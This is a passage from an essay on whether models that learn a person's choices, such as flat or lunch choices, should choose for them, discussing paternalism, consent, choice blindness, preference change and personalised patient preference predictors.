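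Many people, then, will let a rule decide each case for them, at least when they have written the rule and seen what it does. That supports using a rule someone has approved, but a personal choice model infers its rule from their behaviour and might infer the wrong one. Only 28% of participants designed one of the two rules that correspond to a simple utility function. If an analyst fitted such a function to the other participants' choices, it could roughly match those choices but, in new problems, depart from the rule they wanted.

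### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask the person to judge between the model's picks and their own. The analyst would fit a model to several months of Ana's choices and then leave it unchanged. Ana would choose from new pairs of flats, and the model would pick from the same pairs without her seeing the result. Whenever the picks differed, she would see both flats again, in random order and with nothing to show which pick was hers. She would have time to read the full listings before saying which flat she preferred, or that she had no preference.

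The labels have to stay hidden because people often defend a choice they believe is theirs, even if they did not make it. Ana might also value choosing for herself, but that is separate from whether the model picks better flats.

Simply counting how often she sides with the model would be misleading. With only two flats, judging the two picks means choosing between the same flats again. Suppose the model has identified her favourites correctly and she picks her favourite 73% of the time. She and the model disagree only when she has picked the other flat. If she chose again independently, without reflecting, she would side with the model 73% of the time, whether her original choices were mistakes or passing preferences.

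Ana's reflective judgements therefore have to agree with the model clearly more than 73% of the time before they add anything to what a repeated choice would show. The analyst can measure this benchmark by asking her to choose again in a random sample of the disagreements, without the extra time and information. If reflection raises the model's share from 73% to 90%, many of her original choices were probably mistakes by her own reflective standard. If the share stays at 73%, reflection has only produced another choice that varies as her earlier ones did.

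Asking Ana at different times would also help. If she misread a listing, she should switch to the model's flat as soon as she reads it carefully, and still prefer it a month later. If a stalled train changed what she wanted, she might stand by her own pick that evening but prefer the model's later. The case for relying on the later judgement is stronger for a flat than for a lunch.

Judgements about single choices can't show a preference for variety, so Ana should also compare two unlabelled weeks of lunches, one she chose and one the model chose.

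For cheap things such as lunches, the analyst could also test how much Ana likes what she gets. Ana would choose from many menus well in advance, and a coin toss would decide whether she received her own pick or the model's. She would rate each meal without being told which pick it was. The analyst could ask her to guess, to check that she had forgotten her choices. A higher average rating for the model's picks would be evidence of a benefit that doesn't rely on asking her to make the same choice again.

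The experiment should compare the model of Ana's choices with other models, because in research on expert judges, formulas with equal weights did at least as well as models of the individual. If a model of the average tenant pleased Ana as much as the model of her own choices did, the benefit would come from having a fixed rule and not from learning her preferences. Testing a model built from the weights she says she uses would show whether the analyst needed her past choices.

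One person would not provide enough data. If Ana judged 50 new pairs, she and a correct model would disagree on about 13 of them, and chance could easily move her share of judgements in the model's favour 12 percentage points above or below 73%. Two hundred people would produce about 2,700 disagreements, enough to detect an average difference of a few points. But the model could make some people worse off even if it helped on average. To find them, the analyst could check whether the people who preferred their own picks in the first half of the experiment still did in the second.

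## Is it paternalistic to replace a person's choice with a more consistent one?

Replacing someone's choice without their consent is paternalistic, even when the new choice is better by their own standards. Consent mostly removes this objection, but two other problems remain. A person's varying choices may not reflect any consistent preference that a model could recover, and people often value making a choice themselves.

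### Four degrees of delegation

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z if:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X acts without Y's consent, and
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise be good for Y.

A model has no beliefs about anyone's welfare, so in Ana's case X is whoever gives the model its authority, such as the letting agency. Suppose the agency's only aim is to get her a better flat, so the third condition always holds.

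| What the agency does | Does it interfere? | Without consent? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends both listings and says which one the model picks | No, she can ignore the advice | Only if she never asked for advice | No |
| Takes the model's pick unless she objects in time | A little, and more if the deadline is short | Only if the agency never asked her | Only if the agency never asked her |
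| Takes the model's pick under a standing authorisation | It limits what she can do that evening | No, she gave the authorisation | No |
| Takes the model's pick after she has chosen the other flat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Small changes can move an arrangement from one row to another. If the agency omits the flat the model ranks lower from its email, it is choosing for Ana and no longer advising her. If it overrules her to earn a higher commission, the third condition isn't met, so this isn't paternalism, but she has even more reason to complain.

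Other definitions treat the second condition differently. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Paternalism* (2002), requires the interference to be against the person's will. *Internal and External Paternalism* offers three alternatives: the act is against the person's will, without their consent, or contrary or indifferent to their values, preferences or desires. A model that uses Ana's own weights might avoid the last alternative, but if it overruled her, it would still be acting against her will.

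### The defence that the weights are her own

A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is thinking of a balanced diet, which means nothing to the child. A personal choice model seems different because its weights come from Ana's own past choices, not from what the agency thinks she should spend on rent. A model of her neighbour would have different weights.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges in a similar way. A nudge steers people towards an option by changing how the options appear, without removing any. Thaler and Sunstein say their aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein has since proposed "choice engines", AI programs that help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. Such a program might show a car buyer who ignores fuel costs which car is cheaper overall. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants them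 to stay free to reject the suggestion. He also warns that companies could use choice engines to exploit buyers' biases. A choice engine gives the buyer new facts, whereas a personal choice model only applies what Ana's earlier choices already contain.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that algorithms could help people work out which direction is right for them. They define a person's error as the difference between their actual choice and the one they would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Leaving people alone assumes that this error is about zero. A nudge assumes that it has the same direction for everyone or most people. Ordinary recommender systems assume that it averages zero for a given person in a given situation.

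A personal choice model makes the last of these assumptions about one person. Ludwig and colleagues consider that assumption too simple because errors can follow complicated patterns that differ between people. They want algorithms to explain options, supply forecasts and warn of common traps, so that people can choose better for themselves.

Their main example is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement savings programme that predates current AI systems. A consultant offered to discuss savings with 315 employees, and 286 accepted. Of those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% committed to an increase at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. A default that raised everyone's savings would have treated all three groups the same.

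Ludwig and colleagues write: "Interventions are done to people. People do things with tools." The same model of Ana is a tool if she consults it and an intervention if the agency applies it to her.

They also suggest testing whether a person has reached a considered choice by presenting the decision in new ways and seeing whether the choice changes. They call this test imperfect, and a person with a firm habit could pass it without much thought. The test also can't justify the model's picks, because a fixed formula would pass it even if its weights were wrong.

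If a person's own choices are the standard, someone still has to decide which of those choices set it. In *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, Harrison and Ross describe a consulting project for a South African retailer of investment products. They estimated people's attitudes to risk from their lottery choices, then compared those attitudes with the investment funds the same people chose. On this approach, buying an insurance policy can count as a mistake if it conflicts with the attitude to risk that the buyer's other choices imply.

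The approach assumes that attitudes to risk are stable, to some degree, between lotteries and investments. Harrison and Ross argue that anyone who allows for errors needs such an assumption. They conclude that economists have to judge case by case whether such an intervention is appropriate, so they don't think using people's own preferences settles the ethical question.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

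The defence assumes that Ana has a stable set of weights and that her other choices depart from it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject this picture of a person in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. "Preference purification", the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term, means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. They argue that this assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. In their view, economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

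In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the wording seems a poor reason for the difference in price. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. If one person gave both answers, a model that ignored the wording might settle on about $5.12, which isn't what the mug was worth to that person on either occasion.

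In an example closer to Ana's stalled train, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Their hunger while choosing was a poor guide to what they would want a week later, but that doesn't make a healthy snack the rational choice.

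Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell the same product, we can reasonably assume that customers would rather pay less. That would justify correcting Ana if she picked a flat that was worse in every respect, but not choosing for her between a shorter commute and a lower rent.

Hausman replied by questioning three claims he found in their paper: that psychology provides no basis for purified preferences, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying purified preferences. He also distinguished his view from that of the economists they criticised. He supports purification as a way to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people. One could therefore think Ana would be better off with the nearer flat and still object to the agency choosing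 it for her.

In their reply to Hausman, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but maintained that his response also implies an inner rational agent.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without such an agent, by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On this view, Ana's purified preferences are what her preferences would be if they fitted together, and they don't have to exist somewhere inside her. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it doesn't settle which preferences those are, because Ana's choices would fit together whether she always picked the nearer flat or always picked the cheaper one. A personal choice model selects the pattern closest to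 her past choices, and an analyst still has to explain why that pattern should have authority over her tonight.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that people need to be consistent. They argue that people can act sensibly with preferences that are incomplete, conflicting or still forming, and need not revise them to satisfy the axioms of rational choice. An inconsistency may do a person no harm, and if it does become harmful, the person can decide how to resolve it.

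Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment supports only part of this argument. People who had endorsed consistency usually corrected their inconsistent choices, so they treated consistency as binding, but they decided themselves which choice to change. A model that imposes the more common choice makes that decision for them.

### Which corrections defer to the person?

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) asks whether economists can correct people's choices while still deferring to their own views of what is good for them. She sees a dilemma for anyone who relies on hidden consistent preferences to do this. If these preferences are actual mental states, every inconsistency would be a failure of willpower in which people act against their own judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what the person would prefer under ideal conditions, they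 may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take books away from someone who enjoys learning.

Her solution is to start from the person's current ends and ask whether they reasoned badly from those ends to their choice. Ana wants a short commute and a low rent. If she misreads a train timetable and picks the wrong flat, correcting her serves the ends she already has. If she gives commuting more weight after her train stalls, it is much less clear that she has reasoned badly. Balancing the two ends is part of forming a preference, and her ends may not determine a single correct balance.

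Thoma defends a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that allows for such cases. The method first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. One option then counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If neither of Ana's choices is discarded, the method ranks neither flat above the other.

This would greatly restrict a personal choice model. The model could correct a misread rent, but a 73% preference for the nearer flat wouldn't justify a rule of always choosing it. If the agency applies that rule anyway, it needs Ana's permission, because it can't claim to be following an unambiguous preference of hers.

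Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the inner-agent critique, would give up ranking the flats altogether. Under his "Opportunity Criterion", Thoma explains, people are better off whenever they gain options without losing any. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes the book behind this idea as an attempt to replace utilitarianism, the usual ethical basis of economics, with contractarianism. In that approach, an economist should show each citizen that a proposal is in their own interest, instead of advising a planner who acts on their behalf.

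By this criterion, offering Ana the model makes her better off if she can still choose everything she could before, but taking away her choice doesn't, however good the model is. This answer is clear and needs no theory of her true preferences. However, the criterion doesn't help her choose a flat, and it assumes that extra options never make anyone worse off.

### Choosing can be a burden

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) gives the example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would like all of it but would feel guilty about taking it.

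Suppose there is €100 to divide, Norma values each euro she receives at 1 unit, and guilt at not sharing takes away 70 units. If she decides, keeping everything is worth 100 − 70 = 30 and an equal split is worth 50, so she splits the money. If somebody else gives her all of it, she feels no guilt and the money is worth 100 to her. The option of sharing therefore makes her worse off, contrary to Sugden's criterion. A model fitted to her choices would split the money every time, although she would prefer it to give her everything.

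Asking Norma whether she wants to hand over the decision doesn't solve the problem. If she knew the other person would give her everything, agreeing would feel like taking the money herself. The same outcome can feel different to a person depending on whether she or someone else chooses it, which Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky call the Non-Comparability Problem.

Let U(X, x) be the person's utility from choosing x when the available options are X. Adding any amount W(X) that depends only on the list of options changes how good it is to face that list, but not which option on it is best. The person makes the same choices whatever W is, so we can't infer from those choices how much the person gains or loses by having the decision to make.

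The three economists tried to measure this by combining choices with reports of feelings. In the February 2024 version of the paper, 2,740 participants in an online experiment considered ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. In some cases they chose the division, and in others a computer did. They reported the feelings they expected from each outcome, such as guilt, pride and satisfaction. The economists used the participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered, then used those weights to compare choosing the division with having a computer choose it.

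By this measure, people were better off with a given division if the computer had chosen it and they didn't see the alternative. Just knowing about a more profitable option made them feel worse. These are expected feelings about sharing money, so the result may not apply to flats. But it shows that taking a choice away can make a person better off.

In the paper's surveys on other decisions, however, people expected to benefit more from measures to improve their own behaviour if taking part was voluntary. These measures included reminders to make important decisions and higher penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early.

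### Paying to keep control

People will also give up money to make decisions themselves. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked people to pick one of two coloured shapes. In some rounds, picking the right shape won them £10, and in others, picking the wrong one lost them £10. The computer decided at random which shape was right, so everyone was correct half the time on average.

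After 120 rounds of practice, participants could let an algorithm choose for them in each of 120 new rounds. They saw its success rate and its fee, which they paid only if it was right. Accepting would have raised their expected earnings in half the rounds, but the 50 participants in the analysis accepted in only about 29%. They kept control in nearly half the rounds where the algorithm offered higher expected earnings, but gave it up in only about 5% of the rounds where choosing for themselves was better.

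In the rounds with prizes, participants were on average indifferent between choosing for themselves and delegating to the algorithm only when its expected payoff was £8.15, compared with £5 on their own. This £3.15 difference is their "control premium". Some of it came from overconfidence, since participants thought they were right about 57% of the time. After allowing for this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimated a premium of £2.50 in rounds with prizes and £3.53 in rounds with losses. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated, which suggests they knew that keeping control was costing them money.

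Keeping control too often cost participants only about 70p over the whole session, because they received the average result of ten rounds drawn at random. They may also have doubted that an algorithm could be right 90% of the time in a task where they had found no pattern. The paper mentions that dislike of ambiguity might explain some of the premium.

A survey suggests that people's willingness to delegate depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI agent to do, from none (0) to all (4).

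| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none | Wanted AI to do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | about 2.1 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, and less when they worried that delegating would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for other factors.

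Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that participants often wanted to keep final authority. But only 8.8% of usable written answers included an explicit request for approval, a veto or similar control, while 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task. Participants may have taken their control for granted, so the low figure doesn't show that they would give it up. They also knew more about AI than most people and were imagining an agent that does tasks, not a model that overrules their preferences.

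### How much would consistency have to gain?

The gain from consistency, plus the time and effort Ana saves, has to exceed the value she places on choosing for herself. As a rough comparison, control premiums in the shape experiment were between 25% and 35% of the £10 at stake. At d = 1, a perfect model would raise Ana's chance of getting the better flat from 73% to 100%, which is worth 27% of the difference between the flats. Even if all her variation were error, someone with a typical premium would be close to indifferent about using the model. With only five of her past choices between the same flats, the model would raise the chance to 88%, and that gain of 15% would not be enough.

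However, the premium may not grow in proportion to the stakes. If the better flat is worth €50 a month more to Ana, a perfect model would gain her about €160 on average over a year's lease, and someone who gives up 70p to pick shapes might not give up that much to pick a flat. With lunches that differ in value by €2, the same model would gain her only 54 cents on average, and even a slight pleasure in choosing could outweigh that. A veto would let her keep some of that pleasure while the model made most of the choices.

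The Non-Comparability Problem also applies to these premiums. An experiment in which people pay to keep control measures what they choose when offered control, but it can't show how they would feel if the offer had never existed.

### Does consent answer the objection?

If Ana understands the model and freely authorises it, Dworkin's second condition fails and the agency isn't acting paternalistically. For her to understand it, the agency should tell her not only how accurate it is, but also that it repeats her regular mistakes, that it has no information about the nightclub, and that an analyst decided which of her choices to count. Her consent doesn't prove that the model is good for her. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people were little better than chance at picking the agent that matched their own choices more closely.

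Ana's consent can be as inconsistent as her choice of flat. Suppose she would authorise the model on only 20% of evenings. If the agency asks every evening and her answers are independent, there is a 96% chance that she will agree at least once within two weeks. An agency that treats a single yes as permanent could get consent from almost anyone. It would be fairer if the agency asked her to confirm after a few weeks and let her withdraw the authorisation as easily as she gave it.

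But if Ana can withdraw at any moment, her moods can affect her choices again. She could ask the agency to ignore her later objections, and someone who expects to give in to temptation may have a good reason to ask for this. The agency would then have her earlier consent while acting against her present will, so whether it was being paternalistic could depend on the definition used. One compromise is to let her withdraw at any time, with the withdrawal taking effect the next morning. That would keep her mood after a stalled train from affecting where she lives, but it would also prevent her from turning down tonight's flat above the nightclub.

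## Would the model's choices still be the person's own?

The model's choices can still be the person's own if the person knows how much weight the model gives each factor and agrees with those weights. Approving a single choice is weaker evidence that it is their own, because people often accept and defend choices they never made. Living with the model's choices may also change what a person likes, so their later approval could be partly a result of those choices.

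Whether a choice is the person's own is a separate question from whether it is paternalistic. Ana might authorise the agency's model with full information, move into the nearer flat, and still feel that a stranger had picked it, even though the agency did nothing without her consent. A friend who signed a lease for her without asking would be acting paternalistically, but might find a flat that reflects what she cares about in a way that the agency's might not.

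### Three accounts of an authentic preference

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict wants a drug and wishes he didn't, while another wants it and is glad to want it. Frankfurt thought only the second addict acts on a desire he has made his own. On this account, a preference is Ana's own if she endorses it on reflection.

A record of choices shows which desire a person acted on, but not whether they were glad to act on it. Two addicts with identical purchases would get identical models, even if only one of them wanted to quit. If Ana endorses paying €7.50 a minute and regards her choices on evenings after a stalled train as lapses, the model's choice on such an evening is more truly hers than the one she would make, but not if she thinks each day's experience should count. Critics of Frankfurt reply that social pressure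 can produce endorsements too, and that asking whether she endorses her endorsement only repeats the problem.

John Christman, another philosopher, judges whether a preference is the person's own by how it came about. Roughly, it is theirs if they would not reject it after learning its history and thinking about it freely. Suppose Ana values a short commute because the agency spent a year putting stories about miserable commuters above its listings. She might fully endorse the preference until she found out. A model fitted to that year's choices would carry the agency's influence into every later pick. If her preference came from ten years of commuting by train, the model's picks would have a better claim to be her own.

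The third account comes from psychology. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. They and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one. In the strongest version of this view, Ana has no underlying preference for the model to recover. The €7.50 describes how she reacted to the listings she happened to see, and a choice is hers only because she made it.

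Experiments on pain suggest something in between. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes how people consistently paid more to avoid the worse of two pains, but the amount they would pay to avoid any particular pain varied widely with the other pain on offer and the money they had been given. Ana could likewise have a firm preference for shorter commutes without having a fixed price for a minute. A model could then learn that she prefers shorter commutes, but the price it put on a minute, which would determine whether it chose a cheaper flat or a nearer one, would come partly from the way the agency chose its listings.

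### The first vegetarian meal

Suppose Ana orders meat at a restaurant twenty times in a row and then, for the first time, orders a vegetarian dish. A model fitted to her usual choices will treat that order as noise. But Ana may consider it the most important choice in the record, because she has just decided to stop eating meat.

On Frankfurt's account, that one order may express her better than the other twenty. Christman would ask what led to it, because ordering the meal after reading about farming is different from giving in to a colleague's teasing. If people construct their preferences as they choose, she may have become a vegetarian when she ordered, in which case no analysis of her earlier meals could have found that preference. But she may just have been curious, and an analyst who treated every exception as a lasting change in preference would often be wrong.

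One possible remedy is to give more weight to recent choices. If every meal counts equally, Ana has to order 21 vegetarian meals before they outnumber the others, which takes about five months. If each meal counts 10% less than the one after it, six are enough. To respond to a single vegetarian meal, the model would have to count each meal at most about half as much as the next. The latest meal would then outweigh all the earlier ones put together, so the model would always repeat her last order and remove no inconsistency. And if the model orders for her, she never places even the six vegetarian orders that would change its choice.

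The model could also ask Ana about unusual orders, to distinguish a decision from a slip such as pointing at the wrong line of the menu. But this only catches reforms that lead to unusual orders. If she already ate vegetarian food 40% of the time and then gave up meat, her next few orders would look ordinary, so the model wouldn't ask.

She could avoid the steak by vetoing it, but a model that counts all meals equally would keep proposing meat for another twenty meals, even if it treated each veto as a vegetarian order. Someone trying to give up meat might find it harder to refuse a steak every week than to choose from an ordinary menu.

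The most direct solution is to let Ana tell the model that she has stopped eating meat, and to have that instruction override the record. A designer would need to build this in, since the language models in Ellis and Huang's experiment often followed past choices when written instructions conflicted with them. The instruction could also be a resolution that she abandons within two weeks. Frankfurt could still say that the resolution expresses her better than the steaks she goes back to, but that assumes her statements about herself are reliable.

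### How well do people know their own weights?

The best evidence comes from a task very close to Ana's. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to each person's choices.

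In two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. In a third study, where people chose between real films and then had to watch one of the trailers, it averaged 0.57. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for the homes.

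People might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered, as an outsider could from seeing those choices. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for estimating the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about how they choose that observers can't see in the choices themselves.

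This counts against the strongest version of the construction account. If Ana's weights were only a by-product of the listings, it would be odd for her to know them better than a careful observer of her choices does. It also means she could look at the model's weights and say something useful about whether they are hers. However, Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal traits they measured predicted who would be accurate, so an analyst can't tell in advance whether Ana's report is accurate.

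A person can also know their weights without endorsing them. Ana may accurately report that she pays €7.50 to save a minute and still wish she didn't.

### Approving choices one never made

Suppose the agency shows Ana the model's pick and she says it is just what she wanted. Research on "choice blindness" suggests she might have said the same about the other flat.

In the first experiment, published in 2005, 120 students saw pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a magician's trick to hand over the rejected one instead. The students noticed only 13% of these switches immediately and mentioned about another 10% later, according to UCF's *Thinking and Intelligence*, a textbook chapter. Some explained their choice by a feature that only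 the rejected face had, such as earrings.

The effect extends beyond faces to political opinions. Before Sweden's 2010 election, Johansson and colleagues asked people in the street to respond to 12 political statements, then secretly altered their answers to favour the other side. People noticed only about 20% of the altered answers and often argued for the rest. Nine in ten accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. When asked again how they would vote, 10% switched from one coalition to the other and another 22% went from a firm intention to undecided.

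But people may notice more switches than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments in which 64 people chose between photographs while a camera measured their pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened when a person was shown a photograph they had not chosen, whether or not the person said anything. Afterwards, participants could identify some of the switches they had not reported. The evidence is more limited for switches that people never reported at all, because only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable data on them. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

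Both explanations make Ana's approval weaker evidence that a choice is hers. If she doesn't notice that the flat isn't the one she would have picked, we can infer little about her preferences from her approval. If she notices but assumes the model knows best, her approval shows only that she trusts it. She might therefore approve a choice because the model has a reputation for accuracy, even if the choice doesn't match her preferences. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she had also rejected picks from her neighbour's model that were presented as her own.

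These findings are compatible with the evidence on weights because the studies asked about different things. Morris and colleagues asked about a general pattern in 100 choices that nobody had tampered with, while the choice blindness experiments asked people to explain one result that a trusted person had just given them. So asking Ana what a minute is worth to her, before showing her the model's estimate, is probably better than asking whether she likes its latest pick.

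### Does choosing change what people prefer?

Choosing something may make a person like it more. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate several objects, choose between two with similar ratings, and rate them all again. People usually rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that the choice had changed their preferences.

In 2010 Chen and Risen argued that noise alone could produce this result. Suppose Ana's ratings of flats vary from day to day. She rates two flats at 70, although her ratings would average 74 for the first and 66 for the second. She is more likely to choose the first, and when she rates both again, she will on average give them 74 and 66. This 8-point gap appears without any change in what she likes, because her first ratings missed a difference that her choice reflected.

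Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as a general claim. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. In one such design, researchers asked people to choose between two holiday destinations whose names supposedly flashed on a screen too fast to read. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of letters, but people still gave a higher rating to the destination they believed they had chosen.

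Choice blindness provides another test, because the person ends up with an option they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces a second time. Participants chose the face they had originally picked 93% of the time when the experimenter had not switched the photographs, but only 56% of the time when the experimenter had switched them. Some of that difference may be because participants wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said aloud, especially if they had noticed the switch and kept quiet.

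For choices about money, the effect seems to disappear. In *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), participants first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was either obviously better or obviously worse, so whether they took the lottery depended on chance rather than taste. They then chose between the same lottery and a new one, each with its own advantages. They picked the original lottery almost equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it, although real money was at stake and the sample was large. But the first choice was so easy that it gave them nothing to think through or justify. Alós-Ferrer and Granic leave open whether a choice with real trade-offs, like Ana's, would change what people want.

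### When the model's picks shape later preferences

If choices do shape preferences, a person can come to prefer what a model wrongly chose for her. Suppose Ana prefers curry to soup by 0.2 units, but the model has too little data and keeps picking soup, and each bowl makes her like soup 0.01 units more. After twenty lunches she likes the two equally, and after forty she prefers soup by 0.2 units. If an analyst asks her then, she will approve of the model's choice. Neither of them can tell from her answer whether she preferred soup all along or came to prefer it because the model kept choosing it.

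*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) shows how this could happen without an initial mistake. In the paper's computer model, a simulated shopper's tastes shift after each choice towards the features of the chosen product. The shopper begins with no preference between two kinds of product, happens to choose one slightly more often, and eventually develops a strong preference for it.

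The shift can also spread to other features. In one of Hornsby and Love's experiments, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They then became more likely to agree with a political view that the candidate they had chosen turned out to hold. Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had repeated it before. That evidence is weaker, because people who like a product more will also buy it more often.

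The effect may depend on whether Ana feels that she is choosing. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations higher after choosing them, and still did three years later, but not when a computer had told them what to choose. If that holds more generally, recommendations that Ana accepts could shape her tastes more than a model that chooses outright. A veto might then protect her control over today's lunch while giving the model more influence over what she wants next year. But people also tend to grow fond of things they encounter often, whoever chose them, so a model that chose outright could still change her tastes.

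Frankfurt's test can't detect this problem, since Ana may sincerely endorse a liking for soup that the model gave her. Christman's test is whether she would still accept the preference after learning where it came from. She might, because people also pick up tastes from parents and friends and don't consider those tastes fake. She would have more reason to object if the agency earned a commission on soup.

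An analyst can limit the feedback by letting Ana choose some of her lunches every month and fitting the model only to choices she made without the model. Months of eating the soup the model chose may still influence those choices, so the analyst should also keep the original record for comparison.

### Patients who can no longer choose

The case for a personal model is strongest when the person can't choose at all. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman called S, who is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial feeding and left no instructions. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. Somebody has to decide for her, and a model would not be overruling any choice she is making now.

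In many countries, relatives are supposed to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. Earp and colleagues report that when doctors can't say which treatment is best, relatives are only slightly better than chance at predicting the patient's choice. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid that would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences to predict a patient's from characteristics such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient as an individual, because a young woman's own reasons may have nothing to do with what most young women want.

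The personalised version is meant to answer that objection. Developers would further train a large language model on S's own emails, posts and medical records. Ideally, they would add her answers to questions about treatment, or her choices in experiments designed to reveal her values. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision.

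No one had yet built and formally tested this system when the same group replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They point to a prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, which matched or exceeded typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. But that prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, so it is closer to Rid and Wendler's idea than to a model of one patient.

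Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for the proposal. If S's messages reveal what she would want, her family can read them and doesn't need a prediction. If they don't, the language model will rely on patterns from the general population and express them in her style. The family would then have the older statistical method again, but with output that misleadingly sounds like her.

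The dilemma is a little too simple, because many small pieces of evidence can together point to a preference that no single one reveals. For example, an analyst can estimate that a minute is worth €7.50 to Ana although she never said so. A model could add something in such cases, but Marchegiani is right that the family couldn't tell whether it had. Earp and colleagues suggest that the model could give reasons, for example by citing an old email in which the patient reacted to a stroke suffered by the recipient's father. A family could check that such an email exists, but not that it produced the prediction. The stated reason might not be the real one, as with the students who praised the earrings.

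Training also removes the date and setting of each statement, so a joke from ten years ago can count as much as a serious remark from last month. Suppose S wrote for years that she would want every possible treatment, then changed her mind while caring for her grandmother and said so in a single email. The model might still predict that she would want every treatment, because her earlier statements outnumber that email. Marchegiani would use AI to search for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, leaving the family and doctors to weigh them. They could then see that the email came last and why she wrote it.

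Another critic, Bishop, objects that a model built on old data can't allow for spiritual insight or other experiences that transform a person. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on fixed memories of past conversations. That is a fair defence of using the model instead of relatives, but it doesn't show that either the model or the relatives would allow for such a change.

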